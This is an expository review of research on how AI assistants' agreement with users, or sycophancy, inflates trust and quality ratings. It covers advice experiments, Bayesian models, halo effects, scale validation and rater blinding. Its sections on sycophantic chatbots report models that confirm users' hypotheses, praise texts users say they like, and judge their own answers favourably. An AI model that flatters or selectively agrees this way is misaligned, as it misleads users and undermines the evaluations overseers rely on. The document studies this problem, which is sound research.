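They hypothesized that people weight agreement by confidence. An earlier version of the paper (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) gives the example of someone who is 80% sure of an answer when the adviser contradicts it. If that confidence is well founded, the adviser still has a 20% chance of being right, so the adviser should lose some credit but not all of it. If the answer was a pure guess, the adviser should lose hardly any. Unlike someone who only counts agreements, a person who reasons this way can discover that an adviser is better than they are, because a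 good adviser will agree with them mostly on the answers they are surest of.

In the experiment with independent advisers, two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. The 46 participants rated the more accurate advisers as more competent and were influenced more by them, and neither effect depended reliably on whether participants received feedback. In the group without feedback, analysed alone, accuracy had a clear effect on influence, but its effect on ratings fell just short of significance (p = .07). People could therefore tell more accurate advisers from less accurate ones without learning the right answers, though not very well.

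The next experiment, with another 46 people, varied accuracy and agreement independently. The program chose each adviser's answer according to whether the participant had been right, so it could produce all four combinations of high or low accuracy with high or low agreement.

| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Overall accuracy | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
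| Accurate, agreeing | 93% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, disagreeing | 79% | 17% | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agreeing | 79% | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, disagreeing | 64% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The inaccurate, agreeing adviser most resembles a sycophantic assistant. It agrees with participants slightly more often when they are wrong than when they are right, so its agreement is weak evidence *against* their answer. Pescetelli and Yeung note that an ideal observer would become less confident when this adviser agreed.

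Without feedback, participants rated the agreeing advisers as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on ratings. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, but agreement still raised ratings among equally accurate advisers. The reasoning about independent advisers cannot justify this preference, because feedback gave participants direct evidence of who was right. They may have liked being agreed with, or they may have found it hard to track four advisers' accuracy and relied on agreement because it was easier to remember.

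Ratings also did not match behaviour in the group without feedback. Accurate advisers had somewhat more influence on these participants' decisions (p = .05), but the participants' ratings showed no sign that they had noticed the difference in accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people who have to tell several advisers apart on a questionnaire may use whatever comes to mind most easily, which here was how often each adviser had agreed with them.

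In the last experiment, every adviser was 70% accurate and agreed with participants 58% of the time overall, and the advisers differed only in when they agreed. When participants were right, a "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of their confident answers and 60% of their unsure ones, an "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and a third adviser agreed with 70% of both. Without feedback on the right answers, participants rated the bias-sharing adviser the most competent, significantly above the third adviser but not clearly above the anti-bias one. With feedback, they rated it the least competent. Participants who got feedback seem to have valued support when they were unsure, which is when it is most useful, more than confirmation of what they already believed.

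People seem to show a similar pattern when the adviser is a machine-learning model rather than a person. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that without information about a model's performance, how much people relied on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. That effect changed once they learned the model's overall accuracy.

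### Choosing between an agreeing adviser and an accurate one

In *Psychology of advisor choice*, Jaquiery asked whether people also seek out the advisers they have reason to trust. Participants got to know two simulated advisers, one after the other in most experiments, and then chose which one to consult on each new question. Some did the task with the dots and got no feedback on their answers while getting to know the advisers. Others judged when historical events had happened, with or without such feedback.

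When two advisers were equally accurate but one agreed 77% of the time and the other 52%, participants in the dots task chose the agreeing one 61% of the time. In the dates task they chose it 63% of the time without feedback and 52% with feedback, which is no different from chance. The agreeing adviser in the dates task was slightly less accurate than the other (67% against 72%), so participants could still have had a slight preference for agreement despite the near-even split with feedback.

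In the most relevant test, which used the dots task, one adviser was right 80% of the time and agreed with participants 63% of the time, while the other was right 63% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. Jaquiery expected people without feedback to prefer the agreeing adviser, but they chose the accurate one 54% of the time, again no different from chance. About half of the participants strongly favoured one adviser, more than random choice would explain, but they were split fairly evenly between the two, so their preferences don't show in the average.

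In the version with dates, participants placed a marker on a timeline, and the adviser then placed its own. The accurate adviser aimed for the true date, and the agreeing adviser aimed for the participant's marker. People without feedback chose the accurate adviser 49% of the time, and people with feedback chose it 81% of the time. This analysis included only 33 people. The advisers also kept fixed places on the screen, which may have affected choices, but both groups saw the same layout, so the layout alone cannot explain the difference.

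These results are less discouraging than the competence ratings in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment. People without feedback did not consistently prefer agreeable advisers to accurate ones when they had to choose, and people with feedback mostly chose well. However, these choices may not reflect trust, since someone may consult a contrary adviser out of curiosity or because they can already guess what the agreeable one will say. In the timeline task, several participants reported noticing that one adviser tended to reflect their own answer, which is much easier to see on a timeline than in a conversation.

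The evidence that people weight agreement by confidence is weaker than the original experiments suggest. In two studies of the dots task, Jaquiery let participants choose between a bias-sharing and an anti-bias adviser. They chose the bias-sharing adviser 55% of the time in the laboratory and 47% online, and neither figure differs reliably from chance. In the laboratory study, the bias-sharing adviser had no more influence than the other, contrary to the earlier finding. The broader result, that people without feedback favour whichever equally accurate adviser agrees with them more, held up in both tasks.

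The formula also helps explain one of Jaquiery's null results. When participants in the dates task had to choose between an adviser with 80% accuracy and one with 59%, those without feedback showed no preference for the better one. Participants got only about 60% of the dates right on their own, so the two advisers' expected agreement rates differ by about four percentage points, or roughly half a question over the 14 questions they answered with each adviser.

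### Rational trust that goes wrong

The same logic applies to a single report from an unfamiliar source. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) considers a reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. This reader will infer that the newspaper is better when its reports match their prior expectations.

Suppose a user is 90% sure of a claim and thinks an adviser is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a fraud who answers by tossing a coin. The user expects an expert to endorse the claim with probability 0.9 and a fraud to endorse it with probability 0.5. If the adviser endorses the claim, the user's probability that the adviser is an expert rises from 50% to 64%. If the adviser rejects it, that probability falls to 17%. A confident user therefore loses much more trust in the adviser after one disagreement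 than they gain after one agreement, even if they are not vain and don't mind being corrected. A user who was only 50% sure of the claim would not change their view of the adviser in either case.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this gives a newspaper that wants a reputation for quality a reason to slant its reports towards what its customers believe, even though the slant can leave everyone in the market worse off, including the newspaper. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, an account of the research for general readers, explains that such a newspaper will hesitate to report evidence against its customers' views even when it believes the evidence. The model predicts less slant when customers later get independent evidence of the truth, which fits the experiments, where feedback made people better judges of their advisers. A company that judges its AI assistant by users' trust ratings would face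 much the same incentive, particularly on subjects where users seldom find out whether the answer was right.

Philosophers and psychologists have studied what happens when people revise both their trust in a source and their belief in its claims over many exchanges. In the adviser example, an endorsement also raises the user's confidence in the claim from 90% to 96%, which makes the next endorsement slightly stronger evidence that the adviser is reliable. In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), Erik Olsson simulated groups whose members update in roughly this way. Members who initially leaned the same way trusted each other more and more as their shared position became more extreme, which he describes as a snowball effect.

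Critics object that judging sources by agreement works only as well as the beliefs it starts from. A user might be 90% sure of three separate claims about medicines, all of them false. If an expert corrected all three, the user would put the chance that this adviser is an expert below 1%. If a flatterer endorsed all three, the user would put it at 85%. The user would follow the rules of probability at each step and still trust the wrong adviser. In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow used simulations to compare judging sources by how their claims turn out with judging them by one's own expectations. They showed that even otherwise ideal reasoners become less accurate when they misjudge the quality of their evidence.

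Pescetelli and Yeung reached a related result by simulating a network of agents who gave each other advice. Half of the agents began biased towards one answer and half towards the other, but the two groups were equally accurate. With regular feedback, trust did not depend on group and the biases faded. Without feedback, agents came to trust those who shared their bias. When feedback was rare and agents could choose whom to consult, the two groups could become more extreme over time.

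### Rational users of a sycophantic assistant

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths apply this kind of analysis to chatbots. In their model, a user who has seen some initial evidence tells the chatbot their hypothesis about how the world works, and the chatbot replies with an example. If the chatbot is unbiased, it picks the example from the world as it really is, and over many examples the user comes to believe the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks an example that the user's hypothesis predicts, and the user, unaware of this, treats it as independent evidence.

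If *h* is any hypothesis, *d₀* the initial evidence and *d₁* the chatbot's example, Batista and Griffiths show that

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average here is over the hypotheses that users might put forward and the examples they might get in return. Users as a group end the exchange believing what they believed at the start, so if they gave a hypothesis a 60% chance on average beforehand, they will still give it 60% on average afterwards. But an individual who keeps receiving examples chosen to fit one hypothesis becomes steadily more certain of it, even though their only real evidence is what they began with.

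Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction in their experiment with number sequences. Participants first saw 2-4-6, and the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people suspect a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence that followed the true rule.

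| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model, and they also lost most of their confidence. More of them dropped out before the final rating than in any other group, which may have affected the size of that loss. The default model misled people through the valid examples it left out. Every sequence it gave fit the rule, so checking each of its statements for accuracy would have missed the problem.

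The experiment measured participants' confidence in their hypotheses, not their trust in the chatbot, but the two are probably connected. If people judge an adviser by how much it agrees with what they are sure of, an assistant that makes them surer also makes its agreement seem like better evidence that it is reliable.

### What a trust rating should respond to

When users are usually right, more accurate advisers agree with them more often, so a good trust rating will normally rise with agreement. The table shows how the 100 questions divide in the earlier example of a user with 70% accuracy and an independent adviser with 80% accuracy.

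| | Adviser agrees with the user | Adviser disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right | 56 | 24 |
| Adviser is wrong | 6 | 14 |

Suppose a fair rater who knows all the answers gives 6 points out of 7 to every correct response and 3 to every incorrect one. Because 90% of the responses that agree with the user are correct, compared with 63% of those that disagree, the agreeing responses will average 5.7 and the others 4.9. This 0.8-point gap comes entirely from the difference in accuracy. An evaluator who adjusted the ratings to remove it would be penalising the adviser for agreeing with people who were right.

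The target should be narrower: ratings may be correlated with agreement, but agreement should not change them once correctness is held fixed. Testing this means comparing ratings within each row of the table. The 56 correct responses that agree with the user should get the same average rating as the 24 correct ones that do not, and the 6 incorrect responses that agree should get the same average rating as the 14 that do not. If the responses are also alike in style, any difference within a row is an effect of agreement.

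Users who rate assistants on their own will often miss this target even when they reason well, because a sound correction may not have persuaded them. The target is therefore a standard for the measurement, not for users' rationality. To meet it, an evaluator needs information about correctness beyond the rater's opinion.

Advice about a quarrel has no correct answer to hold fixed, so an evaluator might instead compare responses that are equally accurate about the facts and equally fair to the people involved. If the user has only expressed a preference, respecting it is part of a response's merit, so a response that overrides it deserves a lower rating.

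## Why separate survey questions do not give separate measurements

An evaluator who suspects that trust ratings partly reflect whether the assistant agreed with the user might ask more questions. Users would rate how far they trust the assistant, how good its answer was and whether it agreed with them, and the evaluator would read the trust score on its own. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) similarly splits trust into expertise, integrity and benevolence and analyses each separately, because it argues that one generic measure can hide what people are judging.

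However, the same person answers every question. The user with the cold fills in the whole questionnaire within minutes of one conversation, so any change in their mood or opinions from that conversation can affect every answer.

### One impression behind several answers

Edward Thorndike described the problem in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Army officers had rated the men under them separately for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated more strongly, and more evenly, than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could. He concluded that each officer's general opinion of a man had influenced every rating, and he called this a halo.

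In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) produced a halo effect experimentally by showing 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students did not realise that their overall impression of him had affected these judgments. Those who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected their view of his accent, and thought instead that his accent had made them dislike him. Asking users whether an assistant's agreement with them affected their trust rating is therefore unlikely to help much.

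In the medicine example, the user may like the assistant that endorsed the antibiotics and so rate it higher on honesty, knowledge and clarity. An evaluator could easily mistake these three scores for three separate pieces of evidence.

Qualities can also be correlated in reality. An assistant that knows what antibiotics do probably deserves more trust and also gives better answers, so the two ratings should correlate. *Nature and consequences of halo error* (Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, 1993) reviewed the research and concluded that nobody had found a satisfactory way to separate this true halo from illusory halo. It recommended a moratorium on using halo indices as outcomes in applied research. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found no relationship between how strongly the qualities are actually correlated and how much error raters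 add. An evaluator therefore can't predict the amount of halo error from how closely trust and quality are connected.

### Habits of answering

Common method variance is variation in scores that comes from how researchers measure something rather than from the thing itself. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff et al., 2003) lists many sources of it, including the respondent's mood, the shared answer scale and the wording of the items, and cites an estimate that such sources account for about a quarter of the variance in a typical measure. If the same source supplied a quarter of the variance in two otherwise unrelated scores, the scores would correlate at .25. A user in a bad mood might rate both assistants lower on everything, and across many users this would make trust and quality look more closely related than they are.

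Some people also tend to agree with statements regardless of content. If the assistant corrected such a user instead of supporting their plan, the user would still agree that it was honest, that its answer was useful and that it supported their plan. Including some negative statements, such as "the assistant is misleading", balances out this tendency, but people sometimes misread them.

The order of the questions also matters. Asking first whether the assistant agreed draws the user's attention to the agreement, which might make them discount the endorsing assistant's support or feel more grateful for it. If the trust question comes first, a user who has just rated the correcting assistant highly may remember more agreement than there was. They may even have accepted the correction by then, and report that the assistant agrees with them because their views now match.

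The first version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is a questionnaire about robots and other agents. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) recommends presenting its items in mixed blocks, with one from each dimension, and lets people answer "Does Not Fit", which counts as a missing value. Mixing makes it harder to give a run of similar answers without thinking, but the user still has the same general impression of the assistant. The missing values could also make groups harder to compare. If users who were contradicted more often decide that a moral term doesn't fit a machine, their average will rest on different items from that of users who were contradicted less often.

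### What trust scales ask about

Cheng and colleagues used ten items from the second version of the MDMT in their experiments on quarrels. Six of the items make up the moral trust score, and the other four make up the performance trust score.

| Items | Score | How endorsing the antibiotics plan could raise the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate, has goodwill | Moral | Directly, because support for the plan looks kind |
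| Genuine | Moral | Directly, if the support seems sincere |
| Moral, has integrity | Moral | Through a good general impression, or through apparently shared values |
| Truthful | Moral | Because the user believes the claim, or through a good general impression |
| Capable, dependable, meticulous, consistent | Performance | Because the user thinks the answer is right, or through a good general impression |

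The items "considerate" and "has goodwill" make up a third of the moral score. In the experiment on warm and plain replies, approval raised that score by 0.61 points. A rise of about 1.8 points on these two items would produce the whole gain even if the other four had not moved. Cheng and colleagues report only the combined score, so each item's contribution is unknown. But performance trust also rose, by 0.47 points, and none of its four items is about kindness, so the wording of the two moral items cannot explain the whole effect.

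Other questionnaires have similar items. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) adapts the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, a scale for judging experts, to advisers who help students choose courses. The benevolence items include one on how considerate the adviser was of the student's goals. One of the expertise items is about how much the adviser helped or hindered the scheduling. A student whose adviser talked them out of a favourite course might call that hindrance and so give the adviser a lower expertise score.

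*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) presents a new scale with a "relational trust" factor, which covers whether AI tools care about the user's well-being and can show care and warmth. Its "transparency-grounded trust" factor has a different problem, because people rate whether they *would* trust the tools more if the tools explained their outputs or gave sources. Someone who distrusts AI completely could strongly agree, so a high score may indicate a demand for evidence more than existing trust.

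Deleting the items about kindness would remove the most direct way for agreement to affect the score. But the survey would then no longer measure benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues count among the grounds for trust. An evaluator who wants to know whether users believe an assistant's medical claims can reasonably drop these items, provided the result is called something narrower than trust.

### Testing whether two scales differ

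Discriminant validity is evidence that two scales meant to measure different things do so. The classic test is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. In the invented example below, users fill out a survey rating an assistant's trustworthiness and the quality of its answers. They also talk about the assistant in an interview, and a trained coder scores their comments for the same two traits.

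| | Trust, survey | Quality, survey | Trust, interview | Quality, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, survey | – | | | |
| Quality, survey | .80 | – | | |
| Trust, interview | .50 | .45 | – | |
| Quality, interview | .45 | .50 | .75 | – |

The two measures of trust correlate at .50, and so do the two measures of quality. For good discriminant validity, these correlations should be clearly higher than all the others. They barely exceed the .45 between trust by one method and quality by the other, and they are well below the .80 between the two survey scores. The survey's trust score is therefore more closely related to the survey's quality score than to the interview's trust score. This test is also limited because the same user supplies both the survey answers and the interview. A halo effect in the user's judgment would affect both methods and raise every correlation in the table.

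Most studies have only survey data, so they use the survey items to test whether two scales measure different things. One such test, the Fornell-Larcker criterion (Fornell and Larcker, 1981), uses each scale's factor, the underlying quality that its items are supposed to share. For each scale, researchers calculate the average share of the items' variance that the factor explains, and take the square root. The result should be higher than the correlation between the two scales' factors. If trust and quality each explain an average of 64% of the variance in their own items, the square root is .80, so the two factors must correlate at less than .80 to pass.

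*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item Trust in AI Scale to measure benevolence, integrity and competence, but could not separate the first two. The benevolence and integrity factors correlated at .966, above the square roots of their average variance extracted (.814 and .899). Overall fit did not reveal the problem, because the two-factor and three-factor models fitted the data about equally well. The researchers merged the two factors into a single score called human-like trust. This score combines whether users think the system means well with whether they think it is honest, which an evaluator studying agreement would particularly want to keep apart.

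The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, compares correlations between items directly:

HTMT = average correlation between trust and quality items ÷ √(average correlation among trust items × average correlation among quality items)

If items within each scale correlate at .64 on average, and items from different scales at .60, the ratio is .60 divided by .64, or .94. A ratio near 1 means that trust items correlate with quality items about as strongly as they do with each other. Researchers usually want the ratio below .85 or .90.

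### A correlation of .89

In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 participants each read 32 news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. Some participants were told that a human had written the comments, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together, while others were told nothing about the source. Afterwards they rated their trust in the commenter on nine items and gave an overall evaluation on eight adjectives. The two scores correlated at .89, a warning that separate questions may not measure separate things.

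The observed correlation of .89 is about as high as it could be. A scale's reliability is how consistent its items are, and it limits how strongly the scale can correlate with anything else. Reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was .84 for trust and .89 for evaluation. If the two scales measured exactly the same thing, their expected correlation would be about .86, the square root of .84 × .89. Dividing the observed correlation by that limit gives 1.03, and the HTMT would be roughly the same.

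A true correlation cannot exceed 1. The excess may be due to chance, to alpha understating the reliability of a trust scale with such varied items, or to error that the two scales share. None of these would be evidence that participants were making two separate judgments.

On average, participants who thought the commenter was human gave scores 0.76 points higher than those who thought it was an AI, both for trust and for overall evaluation. Using both scores instead of one would have given an evaluator no more information about the effect of the label.

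Some of the overlap is in the wording, since the trust scale includes whether the commenter "displays a warm and caring attitude" and the evaluation scale includes "friendly" and "likable". Some may also be true halo, because a commenter who reasons well deserves both trust and a good evaluation. Nahar and colleagues studied people's views of a comment writer, not an assistant, and did not vary agreement, so their result doesn't show that agreement raised either score. It does show that an evaluator may gain little by adding a quality question to a trust questionnaire.

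Some scales separate the components of trust better. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), affective trust (the emotional side of trust) correlated at .56 with trust in the AI's competence and at .59 with its perceived benevolence and integrity. These correlations are low enough that people could like an AI without thinking it competent.

### Validation studies of trust scales

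The most widely used trust questionnaire in AI research was designed for automation (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000). Jian and colleagues wrote seven positive items and five negative ones, treating trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the questionnaire with 1,485 people, who each watched two videos of AI systems (a chatbot and a self-driving car), one working well and the other failing.

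The single scale fit the data poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was .887, where 1 is a perfect fit and .95 is the usual minimum. A version that treated trust and distrust as separate factors had a CFI of .952, but it did not meet the target on another index. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, a much weaker correlation than the roughly −.95 that Jian and colleagues had found.

Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, but acknowledge that the apparent second factor may come from how the items are worded. All the distrust items are negative, and people sometimes misunderstand or skip over negative wording, which can make one factor look like two. Their theoretical case for keeping distrust separate is reasonable, but the experiment cannot settle whether it is a separate factor.

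Separate trust and distrust scores could still be useful for studying agreement. Participants' positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (.41) than with distrust (−.17), while their negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (.46) than with trust (−.32). Pleasure at being supported might therefore appear mainly in the trust score and annoyance at being contradicted mainly in the distrust score, a difference that a single average would hide.

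The MDMT has five subscales, which rate how reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent an agent is. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) reports that when people rate an actual agent, these subscales often correlate above .50 and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors. The five dimensions were supported by a different task, used to develop the second version of the MDMT, in which 92 people sorted 41 words related to trust into groups. Most used at least four groups. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may distinguish more finely between the concepts than they do when judging a particular robot or person.

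*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) warns that a scale built by having people sort words online may not work reliably in real interactions. A review in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) found that Malle and Ullman's paper met only 3 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. The review lists no validity test in the paper, but notes that much of the detail is in Ullman's dissertation.

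Malle and Ullman argue that correlated subscales can still be distinct if different information changes their scores. In the dissertation's final study, learning that an agent was kind changed its benevolence score more than its other scores. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) found that people rated a robot less reliable and less competent but more benevolent after interacting with it, which a single general impression could not have produced.

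Trust can also change without a detectable change in how supported users feel. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same agreeable chatbot, shown with different banners. A warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. It did not detectably change how understood, validated and cared for they felt. These effects are small, but they count against the idea that users answer every question from a single overall opinion of the assistant.

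An agent's advice can affect several scores at once. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people judged advisers who recommended either acting or not acting in a moral dilemma. Those who recommended action scored 4.41 out of 7 for moral trust, and those who recommended inaction scored 3.80. Among robot advisers, the gap in *capacity* trust was larger, at 5.15 against 3.86. Participants may have thought that recommending inaction showed poor reasoning, or their moral disapproval may have lowered their ratings of the robot's abilities. Agreement is more like this case than like learning that an agent is kind, because it gives the user a reason to revise several judgments together.

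### Whether an item means the same to both groups

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns users to the endorsing or the correcting assistant and compares their average trust scores. The comparison assumes measurement invariance, which means that users who find their assistant equally trustworthy would answer the items the same way, whichever assistant they used. "Considerate" might violate this assumption. Users who were corrected might take it to mean being careful about their health, while users whose plan was endorsed might take it to mean being nice about the plan.

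Researchers usually treat each answer as

item rating = intercept + loading × underlying trust

where the loading is how strongly the item reflects trust and the intercept is its starting level. They then test invariance in steps. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in both groups, metric invariance requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts. Average scores are comparable only if the last step holds.

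Suppose the item "considerate" has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, but an intercept of 1.0 among corrected users and 1.6 among endorsed ones. A corrected user and an endorsed user who both have an underlying trust of 4 would then rate their assistants 4.2 and 4.8 on this item. The endorsing assistant would score 0.6 points higher without being any more trusted.

At each step, researchers force the groups to be equal and check how much worse the model fits. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), which validates a questionnaire on problematic AI use, allows the CFI to fall by up to .010. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) compared men and women on its own scale and found changes of only +.002 after equalising the loadings, −.001 after the intercepts and −.001 after the error variances.

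*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* ran such tests on a trust scale. The items worked the same way for men and women, but some intercepts differed between nationalities, and the researchers had to let them vary. The comparison that matters here, though, is between users the assistant agreed with and users it did not. A scale can work equally well for men and women and still work differently for those two groups.

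### Anchoring vignettes and marker variables

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King et al., 2004) proposes one remedy for differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate themselves and the invented people in a few short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but adjusting for how each group rated the vignettes reversed the order.

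An evaluator could have every user rate an assistant described in a vignette, which gives correct train times but sometimes invents a platform number. A generous user might rate this assistant 6 and the endorsing assistant 7, while a strict user rates them 4 and 5. Both users rate the endorsing assistant one point higher. Using the gap between each user's two ratings removes much of the difference in rating habits, which helps when comparing countries or age groups. The agreement effect remains, because the endorsing assistant took the user's side and the one in the vignette did not. In a randomised experiment, rating habits should average out between the groups anyway, so vignettes would add little.

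Marker variables deal with common method variance. The researcher adds a question that should have nothing to do with the others, such as how much the user likes public libraries, and treats any correlation with it as a product of the questionnaire. Michael Lindell and David Whitney (2001) gave a simple correction:

adjusted correlation = (observed correlation − marker correlation) ÷ (1 − marker correlation)

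Trust and quality correlate at .80 in the invented matrix. With a marker correlation of .20, the adjusted correlation is .75. The correction removes the effect of habits that influence every answer, including answers about libraries. It does not remove the effect of a user's reaction to this particular assistant, because an assistant's endorsement of their plan gives the user no reason to change their opinion of libraries.

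A more useful marker would be a feature of the assistant that stays the same whether it agrees or not, like the instructor's accent in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. An evaluator could ask users to rate the typeface, which would be identical for both assistants. If users the assistant agreed with rated the typeface higher, that would be direct evidence of a halo. It wouldn't show how much the halo raised the trust score, since a halo may affect a vague quality such as integrity more than a visible one. Equal typeface ratings wouldn't show that agreement left the trust score unaffected, because agreement can still raise ratings of "considerate" directly. The evaluator also can't safely adjust for users' reports of how much the assistant agreed, since these come from the same questionnaire.

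### How a biased scale can pass every test

Suppose that agreement raises every user's trust score by half a point and does not change their quality ratings. Adding the same amount to every score does not affect how the scores correlate with anything else. Trust and quality would therefore be just as distinct among users the assistant agreed with as among the others, and the trust scale would pass the Fornell-Larcker and HTMT tests in both groups.

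The effect of agreement could also pass the invariance tests. If agreement raises underlying trust by half a point, an item with a loading of 1.0 rises by 0.5, one with a loading of 0.8 by 0.4 and one with a loading of 0.6 by 0.3. The loadings and intercepts stay the same, so the model fits perfectly. The evaluator could correctly report that users perceive the endorsing assistant as more trustworthy, without knowing whether the assistant earned the extra half point. Invariance tests detect the effect of agreement only when it changes some items out of proportion to their loadings.

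A scale should also respond to real differences in trustworthiness, and the questionnaire that Scharowski and colleagues tested responded strongly. In one video, the chatbot answered basic questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. In another, it gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown. The average trust score was 4.57 out of 7 for the first video and 2.00 for the second.

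Viewers already knew the answers, however, so the accurate chatbot was also the one that agreed with them. A scale that measured only agreement with the viewer would also have passed. To distinguish trustworthiness from agreement, a validation study would need raters who hold a false belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds.

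## Hiding the user's opinion or the model's identity from the rater

A blinded rating comes from someone who does not know a fact that could bias it. In drug trials, for example, patients aren't told who got the real tablet. With AI assistants, an evaluator has to specify what they are hiding and from whom. They can hide the model's name from the user, hide the user's opinion from the model, or give the response to a rater who has no stake in the opinion. They can also give raters more information, either by providing a reference answer or by waiting until the outcome is known, so that ratings depend less on what raters already believed.

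### The model's name

Hiding who wrote a text removes one source of bias in raters' judgments. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had people compare texts by humans and by AI, including news summaries and persuasive writing. Without labels, the raters could not tell the human texts from the AI texts. With labels, they favoured the text marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. AI models that judge other models' work are also influenced by labels. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11.32% to 51.35% as the labels changed.

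Hiding the model's name, as arena leaderboards do, doesn't stop raters from favoring replies that agree with them. A user with a cold still has their own opinion about antibiotics when they can't see who made the assistant. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, ran a double-blind comparison with the older GPT-4o. Its 490 evaluators wrote their own prompts, on subjects such as sensitive life advice, and compared the two models' replies in 850 conversations. They reported sycophancy problems in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's, yet preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%.

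Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but if evaluators had no preference overall, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about one in eight such tests. GPT-4o also wrote more casually and used more emojis, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of agreement. It shows only that a more sycophantic model doesn't always lose when raters don't know its name.

Raters can also identify a model by its style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked answers to 200 medical questions, including their own, with and without names. They favoured their own answers slightly more when the names were hidden than when they were visible, so they were probably responding to style or formatting. People may likewise recognise an assistant they use every day. Raters in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) were told not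 to guess which system wrote a response, but an evaluator cannot check whether raters comply.

Hiding the model's identity is a drawback if the evaluator wants to measure trust in everyday use, where people see the brand and may have good reason to rely on its record. People can also react badly to missing information. In Nahar and colleagues' study, participants overwhelmingly ranked comments with no stated source last.

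### The user's stated opinion

An evaluator can remove the user's opinion from the prompt the model answers, or only from the copy of the conversation the rater reads.

Removing the user's opinion from the prompt stops the model from adapting to it. The user with the cold would ask whether antibiotics help with colds, without mentioning their plan. Even small hints of an opinion make a large difference. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants for feedback on poems, arguments and maths solutions, and often got more positive feedback when the user claimed to like or to have written the text. Naveed and Fain ran the same test on a 2026 model. Adding "I really like" made the default version's feedback more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties, while "I really dislike" did so in only 2.2%. Even the accuracy-first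 version gave more positive feedback in 65.2% of cases when the user liked the text.

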